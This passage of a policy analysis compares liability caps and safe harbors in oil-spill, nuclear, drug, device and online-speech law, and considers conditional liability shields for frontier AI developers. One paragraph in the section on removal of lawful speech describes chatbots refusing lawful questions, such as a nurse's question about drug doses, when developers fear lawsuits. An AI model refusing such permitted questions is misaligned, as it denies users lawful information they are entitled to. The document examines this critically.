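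Shields for AI developers are likewise worth little if courts rarely hold developers liable for what customers do with their models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Cox decision makes it harder to sue AI companies when users generate infringing content, so a new safe harbor for those claims would be a weak incentive. The decision does not reduce the value of a safe harbor for claims that a developer itself infringed copyright by training on protected works, because it concerns only liability for what users do.

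Legislators can make a liability shield more valuable by first expanding the liability it protects against. A developer would do much more to qualify for a safe harbor if the AI LEAD Act were already in force. For copyright, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define when services are liable for their users' infringement, or make some of the DMCA's safe harbor conditions mandatory. Services would then have to meet those mandatory conditions however courts rule on liability, but this would be ordinary regulation rather than an exchange of legal protection for compliance.

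### Would conditions make services remove lawful speech?

A service that can lose its immunity has a reason to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a post earns a website one cent and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit costing $50,000. The expected cost is 50 cents, so the website is better off financially if it deletes the post, even if the post is almost certainly lawful. The author and readers may value the post at far more than 50 cents, but the website doesn't take their loss into account.

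There is good evidence that this happens under the DMCA. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of automated takedown requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that was clearly not the work in question. The DMCA lets users contest a removal, but few do.

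Legal costs can have the same effect even when services win. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) says the decision against Meta will hurt both big and small services. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a small forum may prefer to delete whatever somebody complains about.

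Citron and Wittes reply that unconditional immunity also suppresses speech, because people who face threats and harassment often stop posting. They add that their test would examine a service's whole system, so a service would not lose immunity over one wrong decision to leave a post up. But a service that doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable may still delete too much as a precaution. A list of specific steps would reduce that problem more than a general standard would.

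The objection is weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because a chatbot that refuses a request does not delete a person's writing or stop them from writing something themselves. But users lose access to lawful information if developers respond to legal risk by refusing too many questions. For example, a nurse may have a good reason to ask about fatal drug doses.

How much this matters depends on the condition. A developer that loses its shield whenever a model gives a harmful answer will want the model to refuse anything doubtful. But a developer can meet requirements to test its models for dangerous capabilities, secure their weights and report serious incidents without having the models refuse any lawful questions. However, rules that force companies to publish information raise separate free speech problems. A testing requirement can also encourage needless refusals if the test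 counts every refusal as a success, so a good test would include harmless questions that the model should answer.

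## Liability caps for oil spills and nuclear accidents

Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor can spare an online service from paying any damages. For oil spills and nuclear accidents, Congress instead makes companies pay damages up to a cap, and an industry-funded pool covers some of the rest. An oil company loses its cap if its violation of a safety rule caused the spill, but a nuclear operator keeps its cap even if it broke the rules.

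### How an oil company loses its cap

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the supertanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes owners and operators strictly liable for cleanup costs and for damages such as lost income and harm to natural resources, but it limits how much they owe. The U.S. Code sets the limit for an offshore facility at the full cost of the cleanup plus $75 million. The limit for a ship depends on its size and covers both cleanup and damages. The government has to adjust these figures for inflation, and in 2014 it raised the $75 million to about $134 million.

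A company loses its liability cap if gross negligence, willful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation "proximately caused" the spill. Misconduct by an employee or contractor also counts, so a company can't keep the cap by hiring others to do the dangerous work.

Proximate cause requires a close connection between the misconduct and the spill. Suppose a ship's crew broke a rule about fire extinguishers, and the ship then leaked oil through a faulty valve. The violation did not contribute to the leak, so the owner keeps the liability cap. This makes the condition fairer than one that removes the cap for any violation, but someone has to determine what caused the accident.

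A company also loses the cap, without any such inquiry, if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses reasonable cooperation with the cleanup, or disobeys certain government orders without good reason. These conditions are much easier to check, and they apply when the government most needs the company's help.

A company that spills oil and keeps its liability cap must still pay for damage up to that cap, even if no one proves it was careless. By contrast, Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a merely negligent AI developer pay nothing for a catastrophe.

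### Who has to prove what caused the spill

In 2005 a barge belonging to Egan Marine exploded on a canal near Chicago, killing a worker and spilling oil. The government sued to recover its cleanup costs, arguing that an employee had used a propane torch near an open pipe. The government could not prove this, so the judge capped the company's liability at $2 million.

Egan Marine's insurers had paid more than $8.6 million toward the cleanup. They asked the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a government fund financed partly by a tax on oil, to refund the amount above the cap. The fund refused because nobody had established the cause of the explosion. In *Great American Insurance Company et al v. United States of America* (2014), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the insurers. Under the ruling, a spiller must hand over its evidence but does not have to disprove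 every kind of misconduct that might have caused the accident.

A federal district judge in Boston had reached the opposite conclusion in *Water Quality Insurance Syndicate v. United States* (2009). A tug had capsized while trying to lift an anchor of unknown weight. Its captain had not worked at sea for three years and had first boarded the tug the night before. The judge held that a spiller seeking a refund must show that it is entitled to the cap, and upheld the fund's finding of gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from the care the situation required. The Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, which runs the fund, has kept to this view. Its *Claim Determination* on a barge that sank in 2017 requires the spiller to show that the exceptions probably do not apply.

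The burden of proof matters most when an accident destroys the evidence. When the cause stays unknown, the spiller loses the cap if it has the burden and keeps the cap if the government does.

Other disputes have been about how bad the conduct was. The National Pollution Funds Center rejected a claim for about $1.8 million after finding that Pride Keen, the company responsible for a spill, had caused it by violating a federal regulation. In another case, which involved $1.9 million, a court overturned the center's finding of gross negligence, according to Montgomery McCracken's *National Pollution Funds Center Acted Arbitrarily and Capriciously When Denying Claim*.

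In most of these cases an insurer had already paid for the cleanup, so the insurer lost the money when the cap no longer applied. The threat of losing the cap can therefore influence a shipowner mainly through its insurer, which might charge more or refuse to cover a careless crew.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP had to pay for the cleanup, but the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped its liability for damages at $75 million.

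BP did not try to use the cap. Within weeks, one of its executives told the Senate that the cap was "irrelevant", according to a letter from the US Department of the Interior. Claims Journal (2010) reported that BP also set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. In an October court filing, BP (2010) formally waived the cap while denying gross negligence. Transocean, which owned the rig, and BP's partners Anadarko and MOEX had not waived theirs.

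BP paid far more than $75 million in damages. Individuals and businesses received about $6.2 billion through the fund's first claims office. In a settlement approved by a court in 2016, BP agreed to pay $8.1 billion for harm to natural resources and $4.9 billion for the economic losses of five Gulf states. These three sums total about $19 billion, more than 250 times the cap, and exclude a class settlement with residents and businesses that cost BP billions more.

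The Clean Water Act, a separate statute, let the government fine BP up to $1,100 for every barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP employees had misread a crucial pressure test, and the judge described several earlier choices about the well as "profit-driven decisions". The judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, the cement contractor.

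In a second ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) put the legally relevant size of the spill at 3.19 million barrels. The maximum fine was therefore about $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion if the court had not found BP grossly negligent. BP settled for $5.5 billion, $2 billion more than the maximum without that finding.

| What BP could owe | Ordinary fault | Gross negligence | Difference |
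|---|---|---|---|
| Damages under the Oil Pollution Act | $75 million | At least $19 billion | About $19 billion |
| Maximum Clean Water Act fine | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion | $10.2 billion |

Losing the cap therefore put more money at stake than the higher fine did, and the gap is wider using the fine BP actually paid. But the comparison depends on the size of the accident. If a rig spills 10,000 barrels and causes $50 million in damage, losing a $75 million cap costs the company nothing, because the damage is below the cap, while a finding of gross negligence raises the maximum fine by $32 million. Losing the cap is a strong threat to companies that might cause a disaster, but it doesn't change the damages a company owes for accidents that fall below the cap.

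### What BP's waiver leaves untested

Because BP waived the cap, the damages it owed never depended on a court removing it. A court probably would have done so, because the Oil Pollution Act, like the Clean Water Act, makes an exception for gross negligence, and the judge wrote that the evidence would also satisfy a test of proximate cause.

However, this ruling came more than four years after the spill. If BP had insisted on the cap, people who lost their income might have had to wait until the case ended for most of their money. The trust fund could not have covered the rest, because it paid at most $1 billion per incident, according to *Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability* (Foley, 2010). Together with BP's $75 million, this would have covered less than 6% of the $19 billion.

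BP's waiver doesn't show that other companies would waive their caps. BP was rich enough to pay, wanted to keep drilling in US waters, and may have expected to lose the cap anyway. A small company facing bankruptcy would have had a strong reason to insist on its cap.

The BP case also doesn't show whether the threat of losing a cap makes companies more careful. The threat had existed for 20 years, and BP's employees still cut corners to save money, but the engineers and managers who made those decisions may never have thought about the cap. The threat might also have prevented other accidents, which nobody can count.

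### The Price-Anderson Act

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of frontier AI and earlier insurance markets, cites this as one reason Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act caps the industry's liability for an accident and ensures that money is available to cover claims up to the cap.

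To get and keep a license, the operator of a large US reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large US reactors contribute, whichever plant had the accident. Each reactor's share can reach about $166 million, including a surcharge. With around 95 reactors, this second layer is worth nearly $16 billion, which brings the total coverage to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay their share in yearly installments of roughly $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, estimates the second layer at about $13 billion, but that figure seems to predate the 2023 inflation adjustment.

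According to PolicyRisk, an insurance information site, Congress must review any accident that exceeds the pool and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. Victims would therefore depend on what a future Congress was willing to spend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the third layer, which suggests a stronger promise than this.

Operators give up some legal defenses in return. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator cannot argue that it was careful or that the victim was partly to blame. Victims only have to prove that the accident harmed them. The NRC did not make this declaration even for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so PolicyRisk oversimplifies by calling the scheme no-fault. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal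 costs after that accident.

The cap applies even if the operator deliberately violated safety rules. The NRC can fine the operator or close the plant, but victims still cannot collect damages above the cap. Removing the cap might not help victims much, since few utilities could pay for a major nuclear accident. Compulsory insurance and the pool address this judgment-proof problem by making money available even if the operator goes bankrupt.

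| | Oil Pollution Act | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company's limit | Cleanup costs plus a capped sum, for offshore facilities | Insurance plus a share of the industry pool |
| Effect of a safety violation | Removes the cap if it caused the spill | None on the cap |
| Money beyond the company's limit | Trust fund, with its own maximum | Other operators, then possibly Congress |

### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

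Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion, which is less than Japan's government expected to spend on compensation and decontamination after Fukushima. Insurance and the pool would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion. The operator at fault would owe the pool about $166 million per reactor, the same as every other operator. At a plant with one reactor, that is less than 0.2% of the harm.

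Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, while a 1990 academic study put it at more than $20 million. The estimates depend heavily on how likely a nuclear disaster is, and there have been too few disasters to say.

Operators still have reasons to be careful under the cap. An operator that causes a meltdown loses a plant worth billions of dollars, and the cap doesn't cover that loss. The pool also gives operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They were probably motivated more by the fear that another accident would close the whole industry than by the pool, since each reactor's share was then only $5 million.

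Nuclear insurers also have a reason to care about safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each reactor site. But they pay at most $500 million, so they have little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

Supporters point out that the system has brought the government a modest profit. This is weak evidence, because no US accident has come close to using the pool, and an insurer that never has a large claim makes money even if it charges too little.

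### Proposals to copy the nuclear model for AI

Most proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and requiring them to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies was responsible.

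In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. Careless developers would pay more, unlike reactor owners, who all owe the nuclear pool the same amount. Setting these charges requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward them for honest answers.

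Several authors favor three layers of cover. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions, with the government paying for losses above that. The report argues that the government could "extract something in return" for committing itself in advance. It could, for example, ask for compliance with safety standards.

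*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports a similar design but recommends that Congress wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts. It also calls for governments to license IVOs. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the research.

The amounts in these proposals would be hard to reach. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance, and that specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million. The nuclear pool also has many more members than a pool of frontier AI developers would. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion, about 24 times a reactor's share. If one went bankrupt after causing the accident, the pool would lose a fifth of its money.

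A small pool might still be good at policing its members. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the frontier companies, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that frontier companies should share any liability that the company at fault cannot pay. Both ideas give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But developers would have to show one another some of their secrets, and they compete more fiercely than nuclear utilities usually do.

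Another difficulty is deciding which accidents count. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident". CSIS wants the law to specify the type of failure, the size of the loss and the official who decides. It cites the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The two sides did not settle until 2024. In a commentary on AI insurance, Reddy proposes that insurers assess a developer's whole operation, including its monitoring and internal governance, instead of relying on how much computing power it used.

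*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a conditional privilege. It suggests that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, and cites Price-Anderson as evidence that caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. Price-Anderson is poor evidence for voluntary adoption, because nobody can legally run a nuclear plant without meeting the NRC's requirements. In a voluntary scheme, the most careless developers might stay out, particularly those too small to pay a large judgment anyway.

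The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would leave liability uncapped and void contracts that force other companies to cover a frontier developer's losses. This gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent harm than a cap does, but liability alone can't guarantee that victims get paid. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes one way to raise the money: regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of a license. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A government could combine unlimited liability with a guaranteed minimum payment for victims.

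No one appears to have made a detailed proposal to copy the Oil Pollution Act's liability cap, which a company can forfeit, for AI. Congress could, for example, make developers strictly liable for up to $1 billion and remove the limit if a safety violation caused the harm. But the US has few binding federal safety rules for frontier models, so at first a developer would lose the cap mainly for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

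Proving the cause would also be difficult. Investigators might know that a developer had skipped a required test without knowing whether the test would have caught the problem. If victims had to prove that skipping the test caused the harm, the developer would usually keep its cap. The National Pollution Funds Center argues that spillers should bear the burden of proof because they know the most about their own operations, and because bearing it encourages them to disclose the facts. The argument is at least as strong for AI developers, who control the model, the test results and often the only records of what the model did.

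## Rewards for safety testing in drug and device law

The Oil Pollution Act and the Price-Anderson Act cap what a company pays after an accident. US drug and device law rewards companies for steps they take before any harm occurs. A drug company that studies its product in children can get six more months without generic competition, and a company whose medical device passes the most thorough federal review is shielded from many lawsuits. Michigan went further and for almost three decades protected the makers of federally approved drugs from most product liability claims. Each of these rewards depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs and the riskiest devices before companies can sell them.

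### Six more months of exclusivity for testing drugs in children

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only on adults. Children may need different doses, and some drugs that help adults don't work in children or harm them. But companies have little commercial reason to find out, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug to children without such tests. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children but did not require new studies, and very few companies responded, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007).

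In 1997 Congress offered a reward. Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*, a company earns it as follows:

1. The FDA decides that information about a drug's use in children may benefit their health, and sends the company a written request that describes the studies and sets a deadline.
2. The company has 180 days to agree, or to decline and give its reasons.
3. If it agrees, it runs the studies, using a form of the drug suitable for each age group, and submits reports.
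4. The FDA has 180 days to accept or reject the reports.
5. If the FDA accepts them, the drug gets six months on top of its remaining patent or other exclusivity.

At the fourth step, the FDA may consider only whether the studies fairly answer the request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules. The company gets the same six months of added exclusivity whether the drug turns out to help children, harm them or do nothing. If only favorable results earned the reward, companies would avoid testing the drugs they had doubts about.

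Li and colleagues estimated what the reward was worth for nine drugs, one from each of nine areas of medicine. They worked out the cost of the trials from the companies' final reports, using industry databases of trial prices, and compared it with the after-tax profit from six extra months of sales. Four of the nine show how much the result varied:

| Drug for | Cost of trials | Net return after tax | What the trials found |
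|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $9.9 million | $507.9 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $49.6 million | $242.4 million | No proven benefit, and a warning about suicidality |
| High blood pressure | $14.8 million | $40.9 million | New dosing information |
| Bacterial infection | $18.9 million | –$8.9 million | Approved from infancy, but not for meningitis |

The reward depends on the drug's sales, not on how much the trials cost or how much children need them. The reflux drug earned its maker about 74 times the after-tax cost of its trials. The antibiotic's maker lost money, though its trials gave doctors an approved treatment for infants.

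The assumptions behind these estimates also make it possible to work out which drugs are worth testing. Li and colleagues took 10% off reported sales for discounts, assumed that half of the rest covered variable costs, and applied a 30% tax rate. If S is a drug's annual sales, six months of exclusivity brings in:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × S ≈ 0.16 × S

The median after-tax cost of the trials was $10.4 million. A drug needs annual sales of about $66 million to cover that, or somewhat more if the company waits years for the extra sales. Companies submitted studies of 59 drugs between 2002 and 2004, and the median drug had sales of $181 million. Five of the nine drugs in the sample sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22% of the 59, so the typical company earned much less than the sample suggests. The estimates leave out some costs, such as tests on young animals and the development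 of children's formulations. They also count all sales during the six months as a gain, although a brand usually keeps some customers after generics arrive.

A later study by Sinha and colleagues looked at 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, reports that their makers spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials with 20,240 children. The median cost was $36.4 million. Brennan gives this as the cost per trial, but it must be per drug, because the quartiles would otherwise imply a total well above $4.9 billion. The median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of net return to cost, calculated for each drug, was 680%. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* reports that the return ranged from 80% to 1,270% of the cost for the middle half of the drugs.

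The program produced useful information. In the 2007–2012 group, 31 drugs proved safe and effective for children in at least one study, 29 gained approval for a wider age range and three gained a new use. Among the 59 earlier drugs, 20 got new label information on dosing, safety or lack of effectiveness, and 12 of them turned out not to work in children for the condition studied. But not all results reached doctors. The FDA gave the National Academies a list of 14 active ingredients that had earned exclusivity without any information from the studies appearing on the label. The law requires the FDA to put results on the label, even if they are negative or inconclusive, for studies it has evaluated since September 2007.

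The reward also gives companies little reason to start early. A company that finishes its studies three years after approval gets the same six months as one that finishes after twelve, but spends the money sooner. The written request sets a deadline for the studies, but the FDA can send one for a drug that has been on sale for years. The law itself only requires that the FDA accept the reports at least nine months before the exclusivity expires. Pfizer's cancer drug sunitinib went on sale in 2006 and earned its extension in 2019, according to *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*. Companies can have good reasons to test a drug in adults first, but thirteen years is a long time for doctors to treat children without the results.

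Consumers and insurers pay for the reward, because they wait six months longer for cheaper generics. In 2007, Congress considered cutting it to three months. Li and colleagues warned that companies might then stop testing drugs with low sales, although all eight profitable drugs in their sample would still have made money. Sinha and colleagues suggested a fixed payment for each completed study, or direct federal funding of the research. A fixed payment seems the better design, because it would stop overpaying the makers of best-selling drugs and could make testing a cheap antibiotic worthwhile. But Congress would have to find the money in the budget, whereas the cost of longer exclusivity is spread over everyone who buys the drug.

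### The duty to test drugs in children

Congress also made some pediatric studies mandatory. The FDA had tried to do this by regulation in 1998, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency had exceeded its authority, so Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act in 2003. The requirement covers drugs with a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration (Karst 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt.

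Companies often miss the deadlines for required pediatric studies. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed the new drugs the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023 and found 222 required studies due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 24% of them by the original deadline and 55% by the end of 2024. More than half of the studies had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Of the 117 drugs involved, 64 had gained pediatric information on their labels. New approvals for children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label, but findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs had such findings, so this gap could be partly due to chance.

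Trials in children are hard to run, and some of the delays were probably unavoidable. But until 2026 the FDA had no good way to punish companies for the rest. It could publish a letter saying a company had not complied. It could also declare the drug "misbranded" and ask a court to seize it, but that would also have hurt the adults who relied on the drug. Congress had ruled out fines, and the FDA could not withdraw the drug's approval. At the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), a speaker for the American Academy of Pediatrics said that nearly half of the studies named in the letters from 2015 to 2023 were still delayed, and that nine companies had never replied.

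A law signed in February 2026 lets the FDA seek fines, but only if a company has shown a lack of due diligence and has had 45 days to respond to a letter from the agency. In the House-passed version, printed in the Congressional Record, fines apply only to failures at least 180 days after enactment, which means from August 2026. The FDA still can't withdraw approval over a missing study. Karst argues that the study requirement can ruin a good drug because it applies however little the drug earns. Karst suggests that a company could avoid the requirement by winning approval for a generic copy of its own drug, which the requirement doesn't cover, and then giving up the original approval. No company is known to have tried this.

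Despite the delays, most pediatric label changes have resulted from the testing requirement, according to the FDA's Dionna Green, who told the 2025 meeting that it drives the testing of drugs in children "to a much greater extent than the incentive program". One reason is that companies must comply with the requirement for every new drug it covers, but can turn down the reward if sales don't justify the trials. The two programs' completion rates are not comparable, because the studies of the reward leave out companies that declined it or failed to earn it.

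The FDA can offer the reward, but can't impose the duty, for drugs that treat rare diseases and for uses that the company never sought approval for in adults. The reward also needs no enforcement, since a company that misses the deadline doesn't get the six months of exclusivity. However, the law allows a written request to include studies that are already compulsory, so some companies receive the exclusivity for work they already had to do. That would be hard to justify if the duty were well enforced, but enforcement is weak, and the reward may be why some of the compulsory studies get finished.

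### Why full review of a medical device blocks lawsuits

For medical devices, federal law offers protection from lawsuits instead of longer exclusivity. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has twice decided when this preemption stops injured patients from suing under state law, and the answer has depended on how the device reached the market.

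Most devices take the lighter route, 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the wire through a 510(k) review, which took its staff about 20 hours on average. It had compared the wire with older ones but had neither found the design safe nor required Medtronic to use it. A jury could therefore find the design defective without contradicting any federal requirement, and the Court let the lawsuit continue.

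The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The company submits its studies, design and manufacturing methods, and the FDA weighs the device's likely benefits against its risks. The review takes about 1,200 hours on average. Afterwards the company must make the device as approved, and it generally needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with this approval had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred his claims about its design and labeling. If a jury decided that the catheter should have had a different design, state law would require a design that Medtronic could not sell under federal law without new approval.

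The depth of review therefore mattered because a full review sets specific requirements that a jury's verdict could contradict, and because the regulator has already weighed the device's risks against its benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients after a contraceptive device injured thousands of women, and probably had not meant to take away patients' right to compensation.

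Thorough review does not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. The FDA examines new drugs at least as carefully as devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court allowed a woman who had lost part of her arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker over its warnings. The drug statute has no equivalent of the 1976 provision for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. So a company's protection depends on what Congress wrote and on how free the company was to make its product safer.

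The protection for devices is partly conditional. A patient can still sue if the company broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law, for example by making a device that differed from the approved design. This resembles the Oil Pollution Act's exception for violations of safety rules. But an injured patient may struggle to discover a manufacturing violation before suing, because the company holds the records.

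Another weakness is that a manufacturer can keep the protection after new evidence casts doubt on its device's safety. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires in 2007 because some had fractured, which could give patients painful shocks or leave them without a shock when they needed one. The FDA had approved the wires as a change to an earlier product, a process that usually involves less new evidence than a first approval. A federal appeals court still ruled in 2010 that *Riegel* blocked the patients' claims.

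Few devices get this protection. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the lighter route and gave full approval to 32. The law assigns the route mainly by how risky and how new a device is, so these figures don't show that companies prefer lawsuits to a long review.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

In 1995, Michigan's legislature passed a law that barred courts from holding a drug's maker or seller liable for a defective product if the FDA had approved the drug and the company sold it with the approved label. The Supreme Court later declined to give drug companies similar protection under federal law in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Some other states gave companies weaker protection than Michigan did. Texas, for example, presumes that an FDA-approved warning was adequate but lets patients try to rebut the presumption.

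The Michigan immunity had three exceptions. A company lost it by selling a drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market or withdrawn its approval, by bribing an official to get or keep approval, or by withholding or misrepresenting information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. The last exception mattered most to patients, but a federal appeals court made it almost useless in 2004 by ruling that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The court reasoned that deciding whether a company has deceived the FDA is a federal matter. Another federal appeals court disagreed two years later. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2008 but split 4–4, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

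The condition for immunity required nothing extra of companies, because they already needed FDA approval to sell a new drug. The immunity also protected them when dangers were discovered after approval, unless the FDA acted or had been deceived. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Michigan tried to recover what its Medicaid program had spent on the drug, but in 2011 a state appeals court held that the immunity barred even the state's claim.

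Michigan's legislature repealed the immunity in 2023, after Democrats won control of both houses, and the repeal took effect in February 2024. Supporters argued that no other state had such a broad immunity, and that Michigan residents could not get compensation for injuries from drugs that patients elsewhere could sue over.

There seems to be no good study of whether the immunity affected drug safety, prices or investment. Supporters hoped it would help keep drug companies in the state, but Pfizer announced in 2007 that it was closing its large research center in Ann Arbor. The closure is only weak evidence against the immunity, because Pfizer was cutting jobs in many places and might have left sooner without it.

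Any effect of Michigan's immunity law on drug safety would be very hard to detect, because companies develop drugs for the whole country and Michigan has about 3% of the US population. If a dangerous drug led to $1 billion in claims spread evenly across the country, immunity in Michigan would save the company about $30 million. That is too little to change how the company tests the drug, but Michigan patients would lose their entire claims. An Ohio law that shielded developers of verified AI systems would have a similar problem, because a developer sells the same model everywhere.

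### Applying these rewards to AI

No US agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. Courts therefore have no federal decision like premarket approval to defer to, and a state that copied Michigan's law would have no approval on which to base the immunity. The draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models would not fill this gap by itself, because a power to block models does not oblige the government to examine every model, weigh its benefits against its risks and hold the developer to the version that passed.

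Deciding what to test is harder than paying for such a review. The FDA spends 1,200 hours on an average device, about 30 weeks of work for one person, which would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. The FDA can ask how often a catheter fails in its one intended use, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and developers can change it after release with new instructions, tools or training. Requiring approval for every change would slow developers down in fixing dangerous faults. If changes needed no approval, the shield would soon cover a product that nobody had reviewed, as nearly happened with the Sprint Fidelis wires.

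Private certification of AI, as now proposed, is closer to the lighter route in *Lohr*. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework does not decide whether the model is safe or require the developer to keep any particular safeguard. Under the reasoning of *Lohr* and *Riegel*, that might justify a law that lets a court consider the audit, as California's SB 813 does, but not one that lets the audit defeat the claim. Publishing safety documents under SB 3444 would justify even less. Some narrower AI products, such as software that looks for tumors in scans, already fall under the device rules. The FDA has cleared most of these through the lighter route, so their makers generally lack the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*.

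Pediatric exclusivity is a more useful model for AI policy because it rewards a company for running a test that a regulator has specified, whatever the result. A reward for completed tests encourages testing, whereas SB 3444 would have given developers a reason to test less thoroughly. The reward would have to outweigh the legal and commercial risk of unfavorable results, a risk that Li and colleagues left out of their estimates for drugs.

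The reward for AI developers would have to be different. Six more months of exclusivity are valuable to a drug company because a generic company is waiting to sell an identical drug when the exclusivity ends. AI developers' trade secrets have no expiry date to postpone, and their rivals compete with different models. Pesticide law grants exclusivity over the safety data instead, but a developer's test results are of little use to a rival with a different model. A fixed payment or a preference in government contracts would be easier to adapt.

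Timing would also matter more for AI, because developers replace their models within months. If a company could earn a reward for tests finished years after release, the results would cover models that hardly anyone still uses. The government could reward only results that arrive before release. It could also require basic tests from every frontier developer and reward additional tests that it requests for particular models. The requirement would need a usable penalty from the start. Congress took more than 22 years to add fines to the duty to test drugs in children.

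## Pesticide data and the constitutional protection of trade secrets

The Supreme Court has decided only one case on when the government must compensate a company for revealing its trade secrets. That case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, concerned the safety data that pesticide companies submit to the government. The Court held that revealing a trade secret can be a taking, meaning a seizure or destruction of private property that requires compensation, but it found a possible taking only for data that the government had promised to keep secret. This gives legislators a lot of room to demand safety information from AI developers, though other cases make the limits uncertain.

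### What pesticide makers had to submit

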